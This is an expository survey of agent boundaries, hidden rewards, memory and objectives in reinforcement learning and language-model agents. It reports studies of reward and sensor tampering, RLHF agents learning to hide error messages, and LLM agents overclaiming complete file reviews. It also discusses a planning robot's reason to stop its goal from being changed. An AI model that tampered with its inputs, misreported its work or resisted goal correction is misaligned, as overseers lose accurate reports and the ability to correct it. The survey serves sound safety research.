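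With the box off, the agent can always guess $r$ correctly, because $r$ equals the value of $s$ that it saw one step earlier. With the box on, it must extrapolate from its last real observation, and the 1% deviations accumulate until its guesses are no better than chance. The agent therefore leaves the box off.

In Hibbard's second example, the agent can observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. An agent that watches the variable predicts its next value correctly 87.5% of the time, while one that keeps faking its input is right only half the time.

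In both examples the agent needs new information to score well, and neither example proves a general theorem. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment would gain nothing from further observations. Such an agent would have no reason to use the box or to avoid it.

### Finding the right variable in a learned model

A designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's utility function therefore begins as a description, and the agent looks for something in the model that matches it. The description may match nothing or several variables, and the match may change if the agent keeps learning. A realistic goal such as "John Smith is healthy" would require the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

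Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write suitable descriptions. The freezer shows why this may be difficult. Until someone uses an ice pack, the vaccine and the thermometer always warm and cool together. A model with one temperature variable predicts the readings as well as a model with two, so the robot will learn the shorter, one-variable model. The description "the temperature of the vaccine" will then match that single variable.

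Once the robot discovers the ice pack, it needs separate variables for the vaccine's temperature and the thermometer's. Their past match doesn't determine which one the robot's utility should now depend on. If it depends on the thermometer's temperature, the robot will still prefer the ice pack, even though its utility is over a hidden variable.

### Tampering with the inputs to a reward function

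Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways an agent could corrupt its reward. It could change the reward function, for example by rewriting its code, or it could give an unchanged reward function misleading information. They call the latter RF-input tampering and model it with a variable $\Theta_t$ that describes how observations relate to the facts that matter for the task:

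$$o_t = O(s_t; \Theta_t)$$

Some changes in $\Theta_t$ are harmless, such as those caused by a robot turning its head. An agent tampers when it pushes $\Theta_t$ outside the range its designer intended, for instance by taping a picture over its camera.

In one example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds into a goal area. It sees only four nearby cells, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special cell. It gets the most reward by filling all four cells of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

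When the agent and the reward function share a camera, tampering with it also deprives the agent of information it may need. Giving the reward function its own camera removes this drawback and so makes tampering more attractive.

One solution is to base the reward on the full history of observations and actions. As in Shah's construction, the reward function could give reward only while the agent follows a particular policy that completes the task. On the grid, that policy is to move up once, move right once and then stop. Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer who knew such a policy could usually program it directly.

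The other solution develops Hibbard's idea through a belief-based reward, a form of model-based reward that takes the agent's belief state as input instead of the latest observation. On the grid, adding a fifth fake diamond removes all the fakes and restores the agent's view. The agent may then see the real diamonds again, so a model trained to predict observations can predict better by keeping track of them. If no future observation could reveal the diamonds, the belief state might leave them out, as the predictive state did in the loading corridor.

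Belief-based rewards are still vulnerable to belief tampering, in which an agent interferes with how it forms or records its beliefs. A belief state is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced it. One model might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is the first number, switching from the first model to the second reduces the reward from 0.9 to 0.1, although nothing in the world has changed.

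An agent that judged plans by its future model's output could gain by changing the model. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the agent judge every plan with its current model. But such an agent may try to stop the model from changing, even through legitimate training, if it expects to act on a different model later. It has no reason to do so if it plans as though it will always choose actions with its current model. This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

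The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could look for belief states that the reward function mistakes for success.

### Rewards that only an experiment can reveal

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies rewards that an agent can estimate by experiment, although they are not functions of its observation history. For example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. She cares about the result, although she may never see it.

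Some hidden rewards are impossible to learn about. Suppose one action always leads to a state worth 1 and another to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which and receives the same observation whatever it does. With both possibilities equally likely, a starting state worth 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, every policy has an expected return of 5. An agent that knew the right action would get 9.5. The difference of 4.5 is called regret, and the agent cannot reduce it through experience.

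One could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, which here is always 0.5. This would not change any policy's expected return, but the informed agent's return would also appear to be 5. The regret would then appear to be zero, hiding the problem.

Kosoy avoids such cases by defining rewards over instrumental states. An instrumental state, $\mu$, gives the probabilities of all future observations for every way the agent might act. Two situations that no experiment could tell apart are therefore the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function is a continuous function of $\mu$ that satisfies

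$$R\big(p\mu + (1-p)\nu\big) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

The equation holds because no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two instrumental states from a lottery between them. Continuity means, roughly, that differences in the very distant future have little effect on the reward.

Kosoy proves that an equivalent definition uses an experiment, $\pi$, that is certain to end, and a bounded score, $r$, for its results:

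$$R(\mu) = E_{h \sim \mu^\pi}\big[r(h)\big]$$

Here $\mu^\pi$ is the distribution of histories that the experiment produces. Its average score equals the reward at the moment the experiment began.

In Kosoy's example, an agent wants paperclips to exist inside a closed box. It can shape scrap metal in the box by pulling levers, and sounds from the box give it some idea of what is happening. Opening a shutter shows the metal but also ruins its shape. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to learn how the levers work, but it must then keep the shutter closed to preserve the paperclips it makes. An agent that wanted only to see paperclips would have no reason to make paperclips that stay hidden.

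This definition excludes the previous section's robot, which wanted its heater on, because the heater affected nothing the robot would ever observe. A wider class, which Kosoy calls semi-instrumental, also allows the reward to depend on the history. This class can include the heater, but a robot that forgets its history may never be able to estimate the reward again. The class is also so broad that, for any policy, it contains a reward that makes that policy optimal.

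Kosoy's regret bound covers agents that see the full state but don't know how their reward depends on it. For example, a robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight can see the colours but must find out by experiment which metal is heavier. The proof uses an algorithm that alternates between acting on a plausible hypothesis and running the experiment.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound on time-averaged regret falls to zero roughly as the cube root of $1 - \gamma$. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, making $1 - \gamma$ a thousand times smaller reduces the bound tenfold. For a reward the agent perceives directly, the bound falls as the square root, so it would shrink about 32-fold. The agent can thus learn to pursue a reward it doesn't perceive, but the guarantee improves more slowly. The bound is also larger when the experiment takes longer.

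The bound assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent is destroyed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a robot bodyguard that could save someone by stopping bullets with its body. If a destroyed robot always receives the same blank observation, it is in the same instrumental state whether the person lives or dies, so the reward must be the same in both cases. Kosoy suggests that advice from an outside party might solve this, but leaves the proof to future work.

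### When the designer sees more than the agent

Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if the agent can compute its reward from its own observations, and objective if the reward comes from an outside observer, such as the designer. Their theorem about Markov rewards applies to both kinds of goal.

Suppose the freezer's designer puts a probe in the vaccine during training and gives the robot a reward of 1 whenever the vaccine is cold. The robot now earns nothing for using the ice pack, so it can learn to call for repairs. It never sees the probe's reading, but its rewards carry information about the vaccine. For example, a reward of 0 when the thermometer reads "cold" shows that the thermometer is wrong.

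If the designer later removes the probe, a robot with a fixed policy can continue as before, but it can no longer use rewards to detect a new fault in the thermometer. As with the coffee robot, the designer's extra information makes it possible to express the objective but does not become part of the robot's agent state.

### When human raters see less than the agent

The people who train a language model often cannot observe everything the model can. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare examples of a system's behaviour, and developers train the system to do what the raters prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the agent sees the whole state but the raters see only part of it.

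Let $\vec s$ be the true sequence of states, $G(\vec s)$ its true return, and $O(\vec s)$ what the rater sees. The rater has some belief, $B$, about what happened, and so judges the sequence to be worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B\big(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s')$$

Standard RLHF trains the agent to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

In one example, an agent installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 2, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2, and half of all attempts succeed. An attempt is then worth 0.5 on average if errors stay visible and 0 if the agent hides them.

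Success looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent hides errors, but a hidden failure leaves an empty log. The rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried, an outcome worth 0. The rater therefore values an empty log at −0.4, and hiding errors appears to be worth $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. Training will favour hiding errors unless the rater thinks there is at least a 50% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure. In simulations of this example, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where their theory predicted.

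Raters can also be too suspicious. If they assume that a short log means the agent did nothing, the agent may learn to write long logs that the raters don't want to read.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong when the state determines what the rater sees. Let $J$ be a policy's true expected return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its expected return in the rater's judgement. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates it, so that

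$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

When the policy that looks best is not actually the best one, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either its $E^+$ is larger, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is smaller, which they call overjustification. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

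### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers knew exactly what raters believed, they could interpret the ratings more accurately, but they still could not always infer the raters' values. Suppose a rater who sees a successful installation thinks it equally likely that the agent was hiding errors or showing them. Adding 3 to the value of success with errors hidden and subtracting 3 from the value of success with errors shown would leave every rating unchanged, but it would make hiding errors the best policy.

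Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases, while standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that case did not determine which policy was best.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic to specify a rater's beliefs about entire sequences of states. They instead use features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", to describe what the rater thinks happened. In a well-known experiment, raters watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew about this mistake, they could treat the resulting good ratings as approval of grasping.

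Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs about the available observations span every combination of features that can occur. Developers don't need an exact model of these beliefs, as long as the model's features translate linearly into the raters' features in a way that fits the beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply such features but have not tested this.

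The system that learns from the ratings may also be uncertain about the state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that infers hidden states with an imperfect model and then learns a reward from people's preferences. The paper distinguishes error caused by having too few comparisons from error caused by the model. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first.

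Their guarantee requires that errors in the learner's beliefs do not build up. The condition is

$$(1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

where $\kappa_P$ measures how much the predictions from any two states overlap, and $\kappa_\Phi$ does the same for observations. The care robot's patient, who changed rooms 10% of the time and whom a sensor located correctly 80% of the time, gives $\kappa_P = 0.2$ and $\kappa_\Phi = 0.4$. The left side is then 2.24, so even this simple case falls outside the guarantee. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work there.

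An agent's own account of its work can be unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve language models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

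Smyth and colleagues measured what the agents did but not why, so their results do not show that training with partial information caused the false reports. But a rater who saw only the final report could easily have rewarded a false one. Agents do not seem to make such reports out of ignorance. In case studies from *DecepEval* (2026), they more often recognised the true situation and then left out problems or overstated what they had finished.

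One response is to have another model read the full record of what the agent did. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent against such a monitor, while a separate verifier checks the monitor's accusations. The paper proves that if the verifier is perfect and the penalty is large enough, the agent gains nothing by deceiving. The method still depends on the record containing the relevant facts.

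### Whether every objective is really about inputs

One might object that an agent can only ever have objectives about its inputs, since its policy is a function of them. Even Hibbard's utility is ultimately a function of the history. For any utility $U$ over the world, we can define

$$\bar u(h) = E\big[U \mid h\big]$$

With a fixed model, an agent chooses the same actions whether it maximises $\bar u$ or $U$, so mentioning the world may seem unnecessary.

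However, $\bar u$ depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. When the freezer robot reads "cold", $\bar u$ is high if the robot has left the thermometer alone and low if it has just used the ice pack. A utility that depends only on readings must give both cases the same value, and only a robot that maximizes this kind of utility will choose the ice pack.

The function $\bar u$ also changes with the model. If the robot learns that its thermometer has been faulty for a week, it will assign a lower value to that week's "cold" readings. The objective "keep the vaccine cold" explains the robot's behaviour before and after the discovery. To explain this behaviour in terms of inputs, we would need a function that covers every way the robot could learn about a fault. Such a function exists, but the simplest way to write it is probably to describe the vaccine and how the readings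 depend on it.

The objection is right that an agent's inputs limit how well it can pursue its objectives. But a robot that cannot tell whether the vaccine is cold may still be able to do something useful, such as requesting regular maintenance because compressors often fail. Similarly, Alice relies on general evidence about malaria when she donates, and she doesn't need to see the person she helps.

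### Utilities that agree on all experience so far

Suppose the freezer robot has worked for 1,000 days without an ice pack, and the thermometer has always been right. A utility over readings and a utility over the vaccine's temperature give the same total for this history and for every other history in which the thermometer is right. The robot would have received the same rewards whichever one the designer had used to train it.

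The two utilities lead to different plans once an ice pack is available and the compressor fails. To compare plans, the robot has to evaluate histories that have not happened yet, and utilities that agree on past histories may disagree on new ones. Training for another 1,000 days under the same conditions would not reveal which utility the robot had acquired.

If the reward came from a probe in the vaccine, a single day with a misleading thermometer could distinguish the two utilities. Raters who saw only the thermometer could not provide this evidence, because they would rate a given reading the same whether the vaccine was cold or warm.

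## Memory kept outside the agent

A robot cleans the rooms along a corridor. Its processor receives the current camera image and keeps nothing from earlier steps. After cleaning a room, the robot chalks a cross on the wall beside the door, and it drives past any door with a cross. It never cleans a room twice, although its processor holds no record of which rooms it has cleaned.

Whether this robot has a memory depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. If the agent is only the processor, the crosses belong to the environment and the robot follows a memoryless policy. If the agent is the robot plus the marked walls, the crosses are part of the agent state and give it one bit of memory for every room.

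### Two descriptions of one machine

Let $m$ be the mark that the robot sees, $m'$ the mark it leaves behind, and $o$ everything else in the camera image. The processor computes a single function:

$$(a, m') = f(o, m)$$

If the agent's boundary is drawn around the processor alone, the observation is $(o, m)$, the action is $(a, m')$, and $f$ is a memoryless policy. If the boundary also includes the memory $m$, the observation is $o$, the action is $a$, and $f$ combines a policy with a rule for updating $m$.

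The mark makes more behaviour possible whichever description we use. With two observations, two actions and no marks, there are four deterministic memoryless policies. If a mark can be present or absent, $f$ has four possible inputs and four possible outputs, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible versions of $f$.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling build agents this way in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, combining a memoryless learner with memory bits that it can read and change. They compare the bits to a string tied around a finger. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the learner makes the whole agent behave optimally. One bit is enough for a version of the loading corridor described earlier.

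Writing to the memory requires either extra steps or a much larger set of actions. If changing a bit is a separate action, three bits add only three actions to a robot's four moves, but each change takes up a step. If the robot can instead move and rewrite its bits at the same time, it loses no steps, but it must learn to choose among $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ combined actions.

### The limit of control

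Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. The boundary between agent and environment therefore marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. A robot's motors and sensors usually fall outside the agent. So does its reward, even if a circuit in the robot's body computes it, because the reward defines the agent's task.

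By this rule, the crosses are outside the cleaning robot, even though its policy responds to them correctly. A caretaker can wipe them off, and the robot can draw one only when it is at the wall and has chalk. Applied strictly, the rule also excludes much of what we normally call internal memory, since a robot cannot stop a chip from failing or a technician from editing its files.

Sutton and Barto allow different boundaries between agent and environment for different purposes. They note that one part of a complicated robot may make high-level decisions that another part receives as input. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the pedals, forces on the tyres or choices of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta suggests that the line between actions and observations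 can move as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings.

### Observations that record the past

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* gives a formal account of marks like the crosses. An observation $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if seeing $o$ guarantees that the agent saw $o'$ earlier:

$$P(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1 \text{ for some } t' < t$$

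In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page to keep her place. When she finds the folded page later, she knows she has already seen it unfolded.

The main theorem shows that an agent can shorten its history if the history contains an artifact. Let $H$ be a history with $m$ observations, and let $H'$ be the same history without the observation $O_{t-k}$ that the artifact reveals. Mutual information, $I(X; Y)$, measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another. It obeys the equation

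$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H')$$

The last term measures how much the deleted observation adds to a prediction of the next one. It is zero because the artifact in $H'$ already determines the deleted observation, so the shorter history predicts the next observation as well as the full history does. The shorter history also keeps everything that a history-dependent reward might need, since $H$ can be reconstructed from $H'$.

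The proof assumes that the artifact determines when the earlier observation occurred, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the reader saw unfolded pages on both Monday and Tuesday, then deleted Tuesday's entry from her diary. A folded page on Wednesday would not show what the entry contained, because Monday's observation is enough to explain the fold.

### Learning to use a trail

The same researchers tested whether learning agents benefit from artifacts. Their agents searched for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, where every cell had its own faint pattern of noise. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, then started again. It acted only on its current view and got no reward for following a path or leaving one behind.

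The simplest agents calculated the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels. The researchers varied the number of weights, which they called the agent's capacity, and ran each version 30 times. The table gives the average number of times these agents reached the goal:

| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
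| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| A path from random moves | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path did far better than a 64-weight agent without a path, and about as well as a 400-weight agent without one. Even a random path helped most agents, so they were not simply following the path to its end. They may have used it as a landmark.

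In slides from May 2026 on *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, one of the researchers, argues for calling this external memory. Achieving a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, and capacity can come only from the agent or the environment. If an agent achieves the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest.

The first premise is doubtful because a painted path may simply make the task easier. An exit sign, for example, reduces what a first-time visitor has to learn about a building, but it doesn't record anything about the visitor's past. The number of weights also determined how much the agent could see. An agent with 16 weights saw only 16 pixels, so the path may have helped partly by giving it something to see in a very small view.

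The fading trail avoids the first objection because it records where the agent has been, but the evidence here is weaker. Although the trail raised average performance at every capacity, an agent with a trail significantly outperformed a larger agent without one only at a capacity of 256 weights.

Still, the agents with trails left marks in their environment just by moving, and ordinary training was enough to make them use those marks. A designer could therefore build an agent without internal memory that ends up depending on external records. If someone then erased the trail, the agent might wander, and an observer could wrongly conclude that it had never been trying to reach the goal.

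### When the environment can rewrite the memory

A caretaker who can wipe off crosses can also draw false ones. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), take this to the limit by letting the environment write the agent's entire memory at every step:

$$m_{t+1} = o_t$$

The memory $m_t$ looks like a history of actions and observations. It is genuine if it has one entry for every past step and each new memory extends the last one without changing it. Otherwise it is counterfeit. The agent has unlimited computing power but chooses its actions as though its memory were genuine.

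An agent with a deterministic policy can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the actions in its record. Suppose the care robot gives a pill whenever one is due and the patient is awake, and otherwise waits. If its log reads "pill due, patient awake, waited", somebody has altered the log. But the entry "pill due, patient asleep, waited" passes the check, even if the patient was awake and took the pill.

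Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can exploit this indefinitely. It lets the agent act for a while, deletes the second half of the new entries, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the process. Every recorded action still fits the agent's policy, and the number of alterations grows in proportion to time.

A reliable clock would reveal missing entries, but the environment could replace entries instead of deleting them. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that some environments could deceive a reward-maximising agent this way indefinitely. The agent's behaviour eventually becomes predictable, so the environment can work out which actions to put in the false entries. An agent that seeks only knowledge is harder to deceive because its actions never become predictable, and Orseau and Ring expect that an environment could deceive it only finitely many times. Encrypting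 the record helps only if the environment lets the agent write to its own memory.

### An environment that pays only for chance

Orseau and Ring also describe an environment in which no deterministic agent can earn anything. With two actions, it works as follows:

1. After the first action, the environment gives no reward and sets the agent's memory to $o_0$.
2. It notes the agent's second action, again gives no reward, and resets the memory to $o_0$.
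3. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from that second action. Otherwise it gives 0 and resets the memory to $o_0$.

A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its memory is $o_0$, so it repeats its second action forever and earns 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin earns 1/2 per step on average.

This resembles the earlier case of two states that looked the same to a memoryless agent, but here a larger memory would not help, because the environment would overwrite it. One bit that the environment could not overwrite would be enough. The agent could record its second action there and do the opposite from the third step on, earning 1 every time.

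The randomness must also be out of the environment's reach. Most computers produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a stored number, called a seed. If the seed is part of the memory that the environment resets, the agent draws the same number after every reset and is deterministic again.

### Whether to trust one's own records

An agent that knows about these dangers has to judge how likely its present memory is to be genuine. Orseau and Ring propose weighing each possible environment by how often it would produce that memory. Suppose the care robot reads "no pill yet today". If the log is honest, it shows this for 8 hours out of 24. If a fault keeps resetting the log, it shows this all day. A robot that thought a fault had a 1% chance should now raise that to

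$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.03$$

The calculation is harder when the agent's actions affect the log. To work out which memories an environment would produce, the agent needs to know what it did in the past, but its only evidence is the log. Orseau and Ring average over every sequence of actions it might have taken. They suspect there is no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

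### A goal written in memory

Suppose the robot's instructions are in its memory too. A delivery robot carries a card that reads "take parcels to Ward A", and its policy is to go to the place written on the card. Someone changes the card to "Ward B", and the robot starts going there.

If the card is part of the agent, the agent used to want parcels in Ward A and now wants them in Ward B. If the card is part of the environment, the agent's objective was always to follow the card, and only its environment has changed. The robot moves the same way in both cases.

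Changing a robot's record of its progress is different from changing its goal, although both can redirect it. If someone writes "parcel delivered" in its log, the robot may abandon an undelivered parcel, but it would still take the next one to Ward A. Orseau and Ring conclude that altering an agent's memory might be a particularly effective way to change its behaviour, alongside giving it a goal or reward.

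Whether the robot would protect the card depends on how it makes decisions. A robot that only looks up the next move has no reason to guard anything. A robot that plans ahead and judges its plans by its current goal would expect to stop serving Ward A if someone changed the card, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Once the card has been changed, it no longer has that reason and may guard the new card equally well. A robot that treats the card as evidence of what its designer wants could compare the new card with its delivery log, notice a hundred trips to Ward A, and ask whether the card is correct.

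An agent may also have no goal stored anywhere. In a companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring place the agent's program and memory inside the environment, which also runs the program. They imagine a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, where a small pattern in the agent serves as its "heart" and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. This utility determines which starting program is best, but the program need not contain any representation of it. They add that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or vanish as soon as the two start to interact. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant likewise object to models that treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment.

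### The argument that agency depends on a frame

If the boundary is partly a matter of choice, the question of whether something is an agent at all may be too. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that it is. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Their argument has four premises, one for each property:

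- **Boundary.** Most systems allow several plausible boundaries. A person using a stick may or may not include the stick, an example they take from the physicist Niels Bohr.
- **Source of action.** Whether an action originates in a system depends on which causal variables we use to describe the situation.
- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal, as Shah's construction showed, so we need a further principle to exclude meaningless ones. Otherwise, even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°.
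- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which we could count as adapting. We could also say that it never adapts, because it always treats the same input in the same way.

A reference frame is a set of choices that settles all four matters. Since agency requires all four properties, Abel and colleagues conclude that we can attribute agency only relative to a frame. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work.

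The conclusion follows if it means only that we must make these choices before we can judge whether something is an agent, but not if it means that the answer changes from frame to frame. Suppose a rock has a meaningful goal only in frames where it is not the source of its motion. Whether it has a goal and whether it is the source of its motion then both depend on the frame, but it never meets both conditions at once, so it is not an agent in any frame.

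Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Velocity depends on a frame of reference, but physics has exact rules for converting velocities between frames, and nobody has supplied such rules for agency. But some frames predict behaviour much better than others, as the earlier chess example showed. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing a frame and leave the question open.

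*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives algorithms that identify agents from data about what happens when someone intervenes in a system, and proves them correct under stated assumptions. As Abel and colleagues point out, the result still depends on the choice of variables.

A more direct challenge would be a system that determines its own boundary, as a living cell arguably does by maintaining its membrane. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) develops such an account and presents it as more promising than Dennett's view that agency depends on how useful it is to treat a system as an agent. An observer would still have to choose variables in which the membrane shows up, but the boundary would depend much less on the observer than if they could draw it anywhere.

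### What stays true when the boundary moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows how redrawing the boundary between an agent and its environment can change a mathematical description of the agent without changing the agent's behaviour. In a simple example, two situations are equally common, and the only available action earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. The learner cannot tell them apart, so it estimates the reward at 0.5.

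The learner estimates a value of 0.5 for both situations. If the step that merges them is part of the agent, their true values are 1 and 0, so both estimates are wrong. If a camera outside the agent merges them, there is only one situation, its reward is random, and the estimate is correct. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, although the learner processes the same data and earns 0.5 in both cases.

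Moving the boundary can therefore change claims about what an agent remembers, how accurate its estimates are, and whether someone has given the delivery robot a new goal. It may also change whether a goal concerns the outside world. Suppose a second cleaning robot is rewarded for crosses on the wall, whether or not the rooms are clean. If the boundary is around its processor, the robot wants something in the outside world, but if the crosses are part of its memory, it wants its own memory to be in a certain condition.

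The two cleaning robots behave differently no matter where we draw the boundary. If both can plan, and chalking a cross takes less effort than cleaning a room, the first will clean and the second will only chalk. If someone wipes the walls, the original robot will clean the same rooms again, wherever we think its memory was. A robot that may clean eight rooms in any order needs eight bits to record which ones are done, and moving the boundary only changes how many of those bits we count as the robot's.

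These claims are safe because each describes what the whole system would do if a particular part of it were different. The description of the system must therefore include that part. An observer whose model of the corridor left out the crosses would see a robot with no memory skip exactly the rooms it had already cleaned, and could not predict what the robot would do after the caretaker wiped off the crosses.

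## Whether a stateless language model can have a long-term goal

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Chatbots and software agents are programs that call such a model repeatedly. Like the cleaning robot's processor, the model usually stores nothing from one call for use in the next, and some people conclude that it cannot have long-term goals. To judge this argument, we need to know what the model loses between calls and what it keeps.

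### What "stateless" means

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its weights, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. Its context is all the text it receives in the current call. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program draws one:

$$x_{n+1} \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that to produce a longer text, the program adds the new token to the end and feeds the whole sequence back into the model. A 500-token reply takes 500 rounds. A model is stateless if only its weights and the text affect the probabilities it assigns to the next token. With fixed weights, the context is the agent state, and the weights determine the policy.

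Most systems also keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues note in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) that the system discards this cache when an interaction ends. Deleting it sooner would only cause a delay, because the model could recompute the same results from the same weights and text, apart from rounding errors.

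Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. The model makes random choices only when it draws tokens, so unless it writes a number down, it hasn't randomly chosen one that it could later reveal. When the user asks for the number, the model may give different answers in two copies of the same conversation. A private scratchpad would solve the problem if the program keeps the text. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which leading models failed to keep hidden information across turns even when told to.

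Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the program sends the earlier messages again with each new one.

### What can carry information between calls

Designers have several ways to give a stateless model a record of its past. The simplest is to keep adding text to the context, but the context eventually fills up. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to delete passages from their own context and take notes. On a difficult research test, these models answered up to 52% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for standard models.

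In *FlowState* (2026), the program running the model stores earlier requests and results, and the model initially receives only an index with a short summary of each entry. *MIGRO* (2026) describes a memory that can be transferred from one model to a different model, which then reads the old records and adds its own.

| What carries the information | How long it lasts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
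| Weights | Until the developer updates or retires the model | The developer, or anyone else with a copy |
| Context | One call, unless the program sends it again | The user, the program, the model as it writes, and any website or tool whose output enters the text |
| Summary of earlier text | Until a new summary replaces it | The model or program that writes it |
| Notes and files | Until someone deletes them | Anyone with access, often including the model |
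| Retrieved memories | Indefinitely in storage, but in the context only when a search selects them | The memory software, and sometimes the user or the model |
| Other agents | As long as they keep their own records | Those agents, and anyone who can influence them |

A goal could be stored in places such as the model's weights or a notes file. Removing a goal from the weights requires retraining the model, while anyone who can edit the notes file can change a goal written there. A goal in a notes file can also outlast the model that wrote it.

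### The sceptical argument

The argument against long-term goals has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing persists in a language model between calls.
2. A long-term goal requires something that persists.
3. Therefore, a language model has no long-term goals.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, give a stronger version of the argument that allows for notes and tools. They argue that an agent must remain recognisably the same within and between sessions. If a program feeds old text back to a model, any apparent continuity depends on how someone selected and summarised that text, since the model itself has carried nothing forward.

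They add that models choose tokens at random and can respond very differently to small changes in wording, so even a careful record may not produce the same aim twice. On this view, what looks like one agent working for a month could be a long series of brief agents, each of which reads the record and may or may not follow it.

### Whether anything persists

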